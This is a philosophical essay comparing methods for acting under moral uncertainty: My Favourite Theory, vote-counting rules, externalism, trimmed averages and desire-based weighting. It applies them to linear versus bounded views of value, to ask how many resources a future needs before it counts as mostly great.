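The linear view's numbers, however large, can swamp the bounded view's only if a rule adds the two together. The simplest rule that doesn't is *My Favourite Theory*, under which a person should follow the moral theory she has most credence in. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. It needs no exchange rate between theories, and Gustafsson observes that many people already live by something like it when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

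For someone with only two views, the choice switches at 50% credence, as it does under narrow normalization rules when there are two options. Here the standard for a mostly-great future also jumps, from 0.69 well-used star systems just below 50% credence in the linear view to 5 × 10²¹ just above it.

The rule also ignores how much is at stake on the less probable view. Suppose she has 51% credence in a bounded view with a saturation scale of one star system. She can choose ten flourishing systems for certain, or a 99.99% chance that the whole reachable universe flourishes, with extinction otherwise. On the bounded view the sure ten are better by about 0.00005 of the greatest possible value, so she turns down a near-certain chance of almost all the value possible on the linear view. Gustafsson replies that objections of this kind compare differences in value across theories, and that such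 comparisons seem arbitrary. That reply is fair here, because whether the two views share a scale is in dispute. Her refusal looks bad only if we measure the loss on each view against the value possible on that view, which is a way of putting both views on one scale.

### How many views there are

Suppose she has 40% credence in the linear view and divides the other 60% equally among five bounded views, with saturation scales of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 star systems. All five favor the utopia over the 0.001% gamble. But each has only 12% of her credence, so under My Favourite Theory she follows the linear view and takes the gamble.

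She could avoid this by treating the five as versions of one theory. Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of the same theory only if she is certain she will never face a choice in which they recommend different things. The five bounded views fail this test. If offered a 10% chance of a cosmic future, someone with a saturation scale of one system would keep the utopia, while someone with a scale of ten would gamble.

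MacAskill raised the same problem with prioritarianism, whose many versions differ in how much extra weight they give the worse off. Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with its own defects. The second is that the versions belong together, but then there is a principled way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be deserved, because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

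Bounded views do have such an element, since there is little reason to prefer a ceiling at 1,000 star systems to one at 1,100. However, doubt about where a ceiling lies is a poor reason to act as if there were none. Linear views also come in versions, which differ on what counts as using a galaxy well. If we divide linear views as finely as bounded ones, her favorite theory may be one to which she gives only a few percent credence.

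Gustafsson mentions a coarser variant, proposed by Tarsney, in which the decision-maker follows the comparability class (group of comparable theories) in which she has the most credence. Here the result depends on what makes the bounded views comparable. If they are comparable because they assign the same value to the first small unit of good, the linear view does too, so it belongs to the group and swamps the bounded views. If they are comparable because they assign the same value to reaching the ceiling, the linear view is outside the group, and she follows the bounded group, which has 60% of her credence.

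### Counting votes

*My Favourite Option* tells her to choose the option most likely to be right. In a choice between the utopia and the gamble, the five bounded views now pool their credence and the utopia wins by 60% to 40%. With more options, they can split the vote. Here is how three views rank three options:

| Option | Linear view (40%) | Bounded, scale of 1 system (30%) | Bounded, scale of 1,000 systems (30%) |
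|---|---|---|---|
| One star system for certain | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| 50% chance of 1,000 systems | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 0.001% chance of the reachable universe | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |

My Favourite Option picks the last option, even though views with 60% of her credence rank it last. The rule depends only on which option each view ranks first. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that it takes no account of how far the other options fall short of the best.

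The *Borda Rule*, borrowed from voting theory, uses the whole ranking. On each view, an option scores one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. She multiplies the scores by her credences and adds them up. The middle option in the table then wins with 0.6, against −0.2 for the sure system and −0.4 for the long shot. That result is a sensible compromise, but the rule's verdicts depend on how many options there are. Suppose she has 60% credence in a single bounded view and 40% in the linear view. Between the utopia and the 0.001% gamble, she chooses the utopia. If a third option is added, the same gamble with a slightly lower chance of success, the original gamble beats the utopia by 0.8 to 0.4. This happens because the linear view now ranks the original gamble two places above the utopia, while the bounded view still ranks it only one place below.

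### Second thoughts

Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory because of a problem it raises for people who expect to learn more about ethics, not because of the counting problem. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each view and is about to read a new argument. The argument is equally likely to favor either view, and it will raise her credence in whichever view it favors to 60%. She will then have two options.

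| Option | Value on the view the argument favors | Value on the other view |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 5 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she will choose the partisan option whatever she reads. If the linear view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favor it, so before she reads the argument, this plan's expected value on the linear view is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, compared with 4 for always compromising. The calculation for the bounded view is the same. Her plan is therefore worse than always compromising on both views. This conclusion does not require comparing the views' units, because each calculation uses only one view's numbers. The result holds for any shift in credence smaller than 25 percentage points. Gustafsson gives a second case in which a random event, rather than the argument, determines which choice she faces.

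She could avoid the problem by committing in advance to compromise, but she would then have to ignore the moral evidence she had just received. My Favourite Option and the Borda Rule have the same problem, and Gustafsson thinks it is general. Without comparisons between theories, we can say only that two theories disagree about her choice and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what she could do except follow that one.

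He ends by suggesting that maximizing expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach after all, even with an arbitrary exchange rate, because anyone who keeps the rate fixed never follows a plan that is worse on every theory. He also mentions the possibility that rationality requires certainty in a single moral theory. Fixing an arbitrary rate offers little comfort to someone torn between linear and bounded views, since that rate will determine whether she gambles away a utopia.

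### Doing what is actually right

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the search for a rule. As externalists about morality, they hold that a person should follow the true moral theory, however unsure of it she is. On their view, the linear view cannot swamp the bounded one, because her credences don't affect what she should do. She should take the gamble if value is linear, even if her credence in the linear view is only 1%, and keep the utopia if value is bounded, even if that credence is 99%.

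Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, considers someone who is 90% sure that an act is required, and that skipping it would be only a minor wrong, but who gives 10% credence to the act being deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the act is in fact required, she should do it, even though it is natural to think that she should avoid the risk. Otherwise, holding a false moral view would excuse people who act on it, and Harman denies that it does.

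The argument is strongest for people who do terrible things out of sincere conviction. It is weaker against someone who gives up a utopia after careful thought about population ethics, since many of us would be inclined to excuse her if she turned out to be wrong. One can also hold that moral uncertainty affects what it is reasonable to do without holding that it determines whether someone is to blame.

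Externalism respects unanimity, at least if the true theory is among those the agent takes seriously, because anything they all agree on is then true. She can read more or put off any choice that can wait, but when she has to act, externalism implies that one option is right and gives her no way to tell which. She would then naturally ask what she ought to do, given that she doesn't know what she ought to do. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, observes that it is unclear what this question means, since what she ought to do is the very thing she doesn't know.

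In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, a reply to Harman, Andrew Sepielli answers that such a person is left with trying her best to do what she has objective reason to do. An externalist could accept that much. But trying her best might mean following the most likely view or weighing the stakes on each view, so the person still needs one of the other rules.

### Trimming extreme verdicts

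Statisticians often discard the highest and lowest values in a sample before taking an average, so that a few outliers can't distort it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, apply this idea to moral theories. Their rule uses a cutoff k below 50% and works as follows:

1. For each option, list the theories' verdicts from lowest to highest.
2. Starting from the lowest, drop whole theories for as long as the total credence dropped is no more than k.
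3. Do the same from the highest.
4. Average the remaining verdicts, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest result.

Their example is a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Under a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under a duty-based theory with 1% credence, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The ordinary average is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory that favors this has only 1% credence. With k at 10%, the rule drops that theory from both lists, and the robot goes left.

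The same thing happens to a low-credence linear view. Suppose k is 10%, credence in the linear view is 1%, and the two views assign the same value to the first small unit of good. The linear view assigns the higher value to both options, 1 to the utopia and 10¹⁷ to the gamble, so the rule drops it for both. The rule then chooses the utopia, because the bounded view values it at 0.63 and the gamble at only 0.00001, and 0.69 star systems are enough for a mostly-great future. If the views instead assign the same value to the whole reachable universe, the rule still chooses the utopia, because it trims both ends of the list.

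At 11% credence in the linear view, the rule drops nothing. The gamble's average is about 10¹⁶, and a mostly-great future requires half of everything within reach. Trimming moves the jump from 50% to k, and above k the linear view swamps as completely as before. Szabo and colleagues prove more generally that what they call fanatical domination is impossible for theories with a total credence of k or less, but possible for theories with slightly more.

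Trimming can also override unanimity. In this made-up example, k is again 10%, and the three views share a scale.

| Option | Linear view (10%) | First bounded view (45%) | Second bounded view (45%) | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 5.76 |

All three views favor A, but B has the higher score. The linear view's verdict on A is extreme enough for the rule to drop it, while its milder verdict on B lies in the middle of the list and stays in. (The averages for A here rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1. Without rescaling, A scores even lower.)

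Trimming as much as possible leaves only the middle verdict. This is the *Highest Median* rule, and Szabo and colleagues prove that theories with less than half the credence can never dominate it in that way. With only two views, it gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, but it handles the five bounded views better. The middle verdict on every future comes from the view with a scale of 10,000 star systems, whether the views agree about the first small unit or about the whole reachable universe. The person keeps the utopia, and a mostly-great future needs about 6,900 star systems.

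Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, since any theory with more than half the credence determines the choice, however high the stakes are according to the others. They suggest a moderate k as a compromise. Their method also assumes that the theories already share a scale, including a common zero, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the linear and bounded views are incomparable.

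### Where the numbers come from

Jennifer Rose Carr keeps the weighted sum but tries to avoid comparisons between theories. She proposes that a person assign credences to hypotheses about how valuable her options are, rather than to theories. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the person can take an average.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, asks how a morally uncertain person could be justified in measuring value on different views in one unit. Suppose someone is unsure whether to follow W. D. Ross or Peter Singer on eating fish, and finds that each has written down a value function to maximize. This person no longer has to think about the theories, but still doesn't know how Ross's unit compares with Singer's. Aboodi thinks this difficulty is typical when doubt comes from trusting experts or from disagreement among peers.

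A common unit is easier to find when a person is torn between her own intuitions. Aboodi imagines Inti, who suspects that animal suffering hardly matters but worries that this suspicion is speciesist. If animal suffering hardly matters, she rates eating a fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. Using the same unit, she then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because her disappointment is the same, but eating it is now −6. If she gives the two views equal credence, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she avoids the fish.

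Someone with conflicting intuitions about distant galaxies could do the same. Suppose the utopia is worth 1 on both hypotheses. The best feasible future is worth about 1.6 if value levels off and 10²² if it doesn't. If they give the two hypotheses equal credence, the 0.001% gamble has an expected value of 5 × 10¹⁶. Carr's approach can therefore justify a common unit for some people, but it does not prevent swamping once they have one.

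Makins traces swamping to the source of the numbers. The fault, on this diagnosis, is not in treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Decision theory ordinarily works with what an agent wants, whereas MEC takes its values straight from the moral theories and has to accept whatever they supply. The remedy, weighing the person's own desires instead, amounts to this formula:

expected desirability of A = d(A|T₁) × P(T₁) + d(A|T₂) × P(T₂) + …

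Here d(A|T) is how much she would desire option A if theory T were true, and P(T) is her credence in T. Makins argues that this also solves two other problems. The Ten Commandments assign no numbers to acts, but a person can still ask how much she would want to avoid lying if they were binding. And the desires all belong to one person, so comparing them requires no exchange rate between theories. The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that we cannot compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins answers that we easily compare probabilities under different suppositions, such as the chance of rain in London if it rains in Leeds and the chance of tuberculosis after a positive test.

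In our choice, her desire for the utopia is 1 whether value is bounded or linear, and D is how much she would want the best feasible future if value were linear. With equal credence in the two views, she takes the 0.001% gamble only if D is above about 200,000. With 1% credence in the linear view, she takes it only if D is above about 10 million. The reachable universe is 10²² times as large as the utopia, so she can care a great deal about scale and still keep the utopia.

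The decision-maker still responds to stakes, but only to the extent that they move her, and she may have to reject an option that every theory favors. Her caution, like a bound on the decision rule alone, doesn't change what counts as a mostly-great future if value is linear.

How far the remedy works depends on how strongly moral judgments motivate people. If judging an act right always gives a person some motive to do it, other motives can still outweigh it, and her desires need not grow in proportion to the values the linear view assigns. Makins concedes that the remedy would fail if such judgments overrode every other motive, a stronger view that J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato.

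## One choice worked through under each method

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply several methods to a single choice between two options. The person choosing has equal credence in the linear view, a view with both a ceiling and a floor on value, and a view with only a ceiling. The safety-focused option will probably lead to a common-sense utopia. The upside-focused option has a good chance of leading to the best feasible future, but also a one-in-ten chance of leading to the worst.

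| Outcome | Linear view | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Chance under safety option | Chance under upside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

The safety option has an expected value of 0.05 on the linear view and 0.77 on each of the others. The upside option is worth 0.6 on the linear view and on the view with both bounds. On the ceiling-only view it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −999.3, which is far worse than extinction.

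Two of the three views favor safety, so a rule that counts the views favoring each option, such as My Favourite Option, picks it. Methods that weigh how strongly each view prefers an option often pick the other one.

### The results

The scores in the table below put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 after the views are combined.

| Method | Common-sense utopia | Better option | Safety option | Upside option |
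|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views agree on extinction to best | 0.53 | Safety | 0.53 | −333 |
| Views agree on worst to best | 0.40 | Upside | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Views agree on worst to extinction | 0.40 | Upside | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Equal variance, outcomes weighted equally | 0.38 | Upside | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise chain | 0.0003 | Upside | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Nash bargaining, worst future as disagreement point | 0.34 | Upside | 0.36 | 0.52 |
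| Nash bargaining, extinction as disagreement point | 0.04 | Safety | 0.31 | Excluded |

The utopia counts as mostly great only in the first row, which simply averages the numbers in the opening table.

To give each view the same range from worst to best, we divide the first two columns of values by 2 and the third by 10,001. The upside option then scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the safety option scores 0.025 + 0.385 plus a negligible amount, or about 0.41. The ceiling-only view now lowers the upside option's score by only 0.1, down from 999 before the rescaling.

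To equalize variance, we divide the values by standard deviations of 0.71, 0.79 and 4,330. The upside option's three values become 0.85, 0.76 and −0.23, which average 0.46. The safety option's values become 0.07, 0.98 and almost zero, which average 0.35. The best feasible future averages 0.89 on this scale, and we divide the averages by that to get the scores in the table.

The pairwise chain multiplies the linear column by 10,000 to make suffering equally bad on the linear and ceiling-only views. The upside option then totals 6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3, or about 5,001, compared with 502 for safety and 10,002 for the best feasible future.

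Nash bargaining compares products of gains. Measured from the worst feasible future, the safety option's gains are 1.05, 1.77 and 10,000.77, with a product of about 18,600. The upside option's gains are 1.6, 1.6 and 9,000.7, with a product of about 23,000. Measured from extinction, the upside option is a loss on the ceiling-only view, so the rule excludes it. That would happen however little credence she had in the ceiling-only view, as long as it was above zero. Allowing her to randomize between the options changes neither choice. (Because bargaining violates independence, its scores only show which gambles it ranks as equally good. They can't be averaged like ordinary values.)

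For all the methods that add, two numbers determine the choice. Let v be the utopia's score, and let R be how many times as bad the worst feasible future is as the best is good. The safety option is worth 0.05 + 0.9v and the upside option is worth 0.7 − 0.1R, so the upside option is better when

R < 6.5 − 9v

In the first row of the table, R is 3,334. In the next four it is between 1.5 and 2, well below the limit.

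### The measure behind the variance result

Moorhouse and MacAskill report a different result for variance, with the two options about equally attractive and safety slightly ahead. They describe their measure only as "some fixed prior distribution over outcomes" and give the weights in an accompanying spreadsheet.

Equal weights cannot produce the paper's result with the values above. The paper also claims that the linear view has the largest gap between extinction and the best feasible future, which limits the weights that could produce it. If the measure covers only these four outcomes, the worst future must have less than about a thirteenth of the best future's weight for that claim to hold and safety to win.

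Suppose the best future has a weight of 10% and the worst 0.5%, with the rest split evenly between extinction and the utopia. The safety option then averages 0.65 standard deviations and the upside option 0.64. The standard deviation on the ceiling-only view falls from 4,330 to 705, so the upside option's loss of about 1,000 on that view equals 1.4 standard deviations instead of 0.23.

A prior of this kind is reasonable. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) expects some future actors to try to maximize the good and far fewer to try to maximize the bad. Oddly, though, the less likely the prior makes the worst future, the more a given chance of it counts against an option. So someone who changed her prior because she had become more optimistic about human nature could become more cautious.

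The utopia's score changes less, from 0.33 with these weights to 0.38 with equal ones, so the measure can reverse which option is chosen without making the utopia mostly great.

### Target widths and credences

The utopia's score shows whether that future passes the halfway mark, but not how many resources a future needs to pass it. To estimate that, suppose the best feasible future uses the resources of 10,000 utopias, which fits the linear column, and that value on both bounded views follows an exponential curve that reaches 0.8 at one utopia. The second column of the next table gives the resources a mostly-great future needs if it uses them as well as possible.

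The other two columns vary her credences. In each case, she divides the remaining credence equally between the other two views.

| Method | Utopias' worth of resources needed, out of 10,000 | One utopia is mostly great if credence in the linear view is below | Safety option wins if credence in the ceiling-only view is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views agree on extinction to best | 0.86 | 37.5% | 0.02% |
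| Views agree on worst to best | 4.6 | 23% | 49% |
| Equal variance, outcomes weighted equally | 509 | 21% | 55% |
| Pairwise chain | 5,000 | 0.006% | 73% |

The second and third methods give the utopia nearly the same score, 0.40 and 0.38, but the targets differ by a factor of about 100. When the views agree on the gap between worst and best, the two bounded views together account for very slightly more than half the value of the best feasible future, so a civilization can reach half with a few solar systems. Under equal variance they account for 47%, so reaching half also requires value from the linear view, which takes about 5% of everything within reach. A small change in credence would move the bounded views' share across one half under either method.

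The pairwise chain is much less sensitive. Even at 1% credence, the linear view supplies 99% of the best feasible future's value. The result is almost the same if the views instead agree on the value of the first small good, as in the first weighted average. On the exponential curve, the utopia then scores 0.0002 and the upside option wins.

### When the downside swamps

When the views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best outcome, a credence of about one in 5,300 in the ceiling-only view is enough to determine the choice. Without that view, someone with equal credence in the other two would favor the upside option by 0.60 to 0.41.

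With equal credence in all three views, this method also makes avoiding terrible futures the dominant concern. The worst feasible future is 3,334 times as bad as the best is good, so a 0.03% chance of the worst outweighs a 99.97% chance of the best. Almost any reduction in the probability of the worst future would take priority over almost any improvement to a good one.

The figure of −10,000 is also modest. If a common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling but suffering keeps adding up across 10²² star systems, the worst case is more than 10²² times as far from zero as the ceiling is. Forethought concludes that on such a view humanity's survival has negative expected value if the worst case has a chance above one in 10²². If the views are scaled so that the gap between extinction and the best outcome is the same size on each, a credence of about two in 10²² in the ceiling-only view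 would decide between the two options.

Giving every bounded view a floor might avoid this, but *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against floors with the example of a solar system in which a huge number of beings will live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology might bring a painless end before the suffering begins, but would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. On a view whose floor is close to the value of the original hell, a very small chance would be enough, because ten times as much suffering would hardly count as worse.

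The asymmetry also remains if the ceiling works differently. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a reader called OscarD suggests what amounts to a variable value view, except that value falls in proportion to population when average welfare is negative. MacAskill traces the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and expects that near-term extinction would probably have very positive expected value on this version. Moorhouse and MacAskill note, however, that human extinction might not be an improvement if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and were more likely to produce terrible futures.

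Under most of the other methods, it matters very little how bad the worst future is on the ceiling-only view. When the views agree on worst to best, or have equal variance, making that future worse enlarges the ceiling-only view's unit by the same proportion, and the upside option wins however bad the future is. The badness also matters little under the pairwise chain, which matches the linear and ceiling-only views on suffering. A universe of flourishing exactly offsets one of suffering on the linear view, so doubling the badness of the worst future also doubles the goodness of the best one. But when the views agree on extinction to best, the upside option wins only if the worst future on the ceiling-only view is less than about three times as bad as the best is good.

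How the linear view weighs bad against good matters more. Suppose that on this view the worst feasible future is k times as bad as the best is good. Under the pairwise chain, the upside option wins only if k is below about 3.25. Many people who accept linear value might think a universe of torture is bad enough to put k above that.

MacAskill estimates in draft work that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If we apply that range to the best and worst feasible futures, R is between 4 and 10. With the utopia's score at 0.38, the upside option wins only if R is below 3.1, so safety wins throughout the range. With a score near zero, as in the pairwise chain, the limit is 6.5, so the upside option wins in the lower part of the range and safety wins in the upper part. The upside option's wins in the results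 table therefore depend on treating the worst future as at most about twice as bad as the best is good.

Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series set negative futures aside to keep its argument focused, but that they are neither very unlikely nor safe to ignore. At least in this example, negative futures often determine which option is better.

### Are the fair methods fussy?

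Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance the most plausible statistical method and the pairwise chain the most plausible non-statistical one. They find that the linear view has the largest gap under both, so they tentatively conclude that it should account for most of the difference in value among options better than extinction, which would make both methods fussy.

They seem right to reject the one easygoing result in the table, which comes from setting every view's best feasible future to 1. MacAskill calls that step "a big mistake" that seems natural only because of the notation. He is answering the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues for concentrating on worlds where good outcomes are easy to reach, because success there secures the whole optimum. MacAskill accepts the argument for worlds where people are likely to converge on the best values. But if good outcomes are easy only because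 value is bounded, we first have to compare how much is at stake on each view. In our example, when all the maximums are set to 1, moving from extinction to the utopia gains 8,000 times as much on the bounded views as on the linear view. Under the pairwise chain, the linear view gains slightly more.

The pairwise chain strongly supports the fussy conclusion, because it requires a future to use half of everything within reach, or all of it at half the best possible efficiency. The case from variance is weaker.

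A view can have a larger gap than any other view without accounting for most of the total. With equal weights on the outcomes and equal credence in the views, the linear view accounts for only 53% of the value of the best feasible future. If the linear view gets 20% credence and the other views split the rest equally, it accounts for 36%, and a single utopia scores 0.51.

The linear view's gap is not always the largest, either. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares five ways of matching views and finds that none makes the best outcomes better on a bounded view than on an unbounded one. For variance, the argument assumes that the bounded view's worst outcomes are further from zero than its best. In our example, the view bounded above and below doesn't meet that condition. If the worst future has a weight of 2% and the other three outcomes share the rest equally, the gap is 2.07 standard deviations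 on that view and 1.99 on the linear view.

Mostly-great futures need not be rare even where the variance method requires 5% of the reachable resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement of other star systems is feasible and even likely if humanity survives. A civilization that filled the reachable universe would pass the halfway mark if it used its resources with at least 5% of the maximum possible efficiency. Whether the variance method is fussy then depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than typical ones.

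If typical uses are a thousandth as good as the best, the civilization scores only 0.47. Forethought is agnostic about whether the difference is that large. In a survey it cites, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too.

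Forethought also raises a problem like the one about amplified theories. If someone gives a view a lot of weight because, on that view, the best uses of resources are a thousand times as good as ordinary ones, they should probably also have some credence in views on which the best uses are a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good. The expected value of the best future may then have no finite limit. The paper takes this as a sign that equalizing variance, or matching views on a small familiar difference, gives too much weight to views with an extreme upside.

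For variance, this depends on the measure. With equal weights on four outcomes, no view can place the best feasible future more than 2.8 standard deviations above extinction. The limit is higher if the measure gives little weight to the best future or to extinction. The pairwise chain, which gives the fussy conclusion its strongest support, has no such limit and is therefore more exposed to this problem.

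The example's choice of bounded views favors the opposite conclusion. Both views subtract bads from goods before applying a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the only easygoing way to build a bounded view, but they find it implausible because of what they call *scale tipping*. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering are exactly offset by a larger number of flourishing galaxies, so that the whole is no better than extinction. On these views, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this future mostly great.

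If the example's bounded views counted goods and bads separately, every method in the table would be more sensitive to suffering, including the one under which the utopia now counts as mostly great. On such a view, one star system's worth of bads among 10²² systems can be enough to keep a future below the halfway mark.
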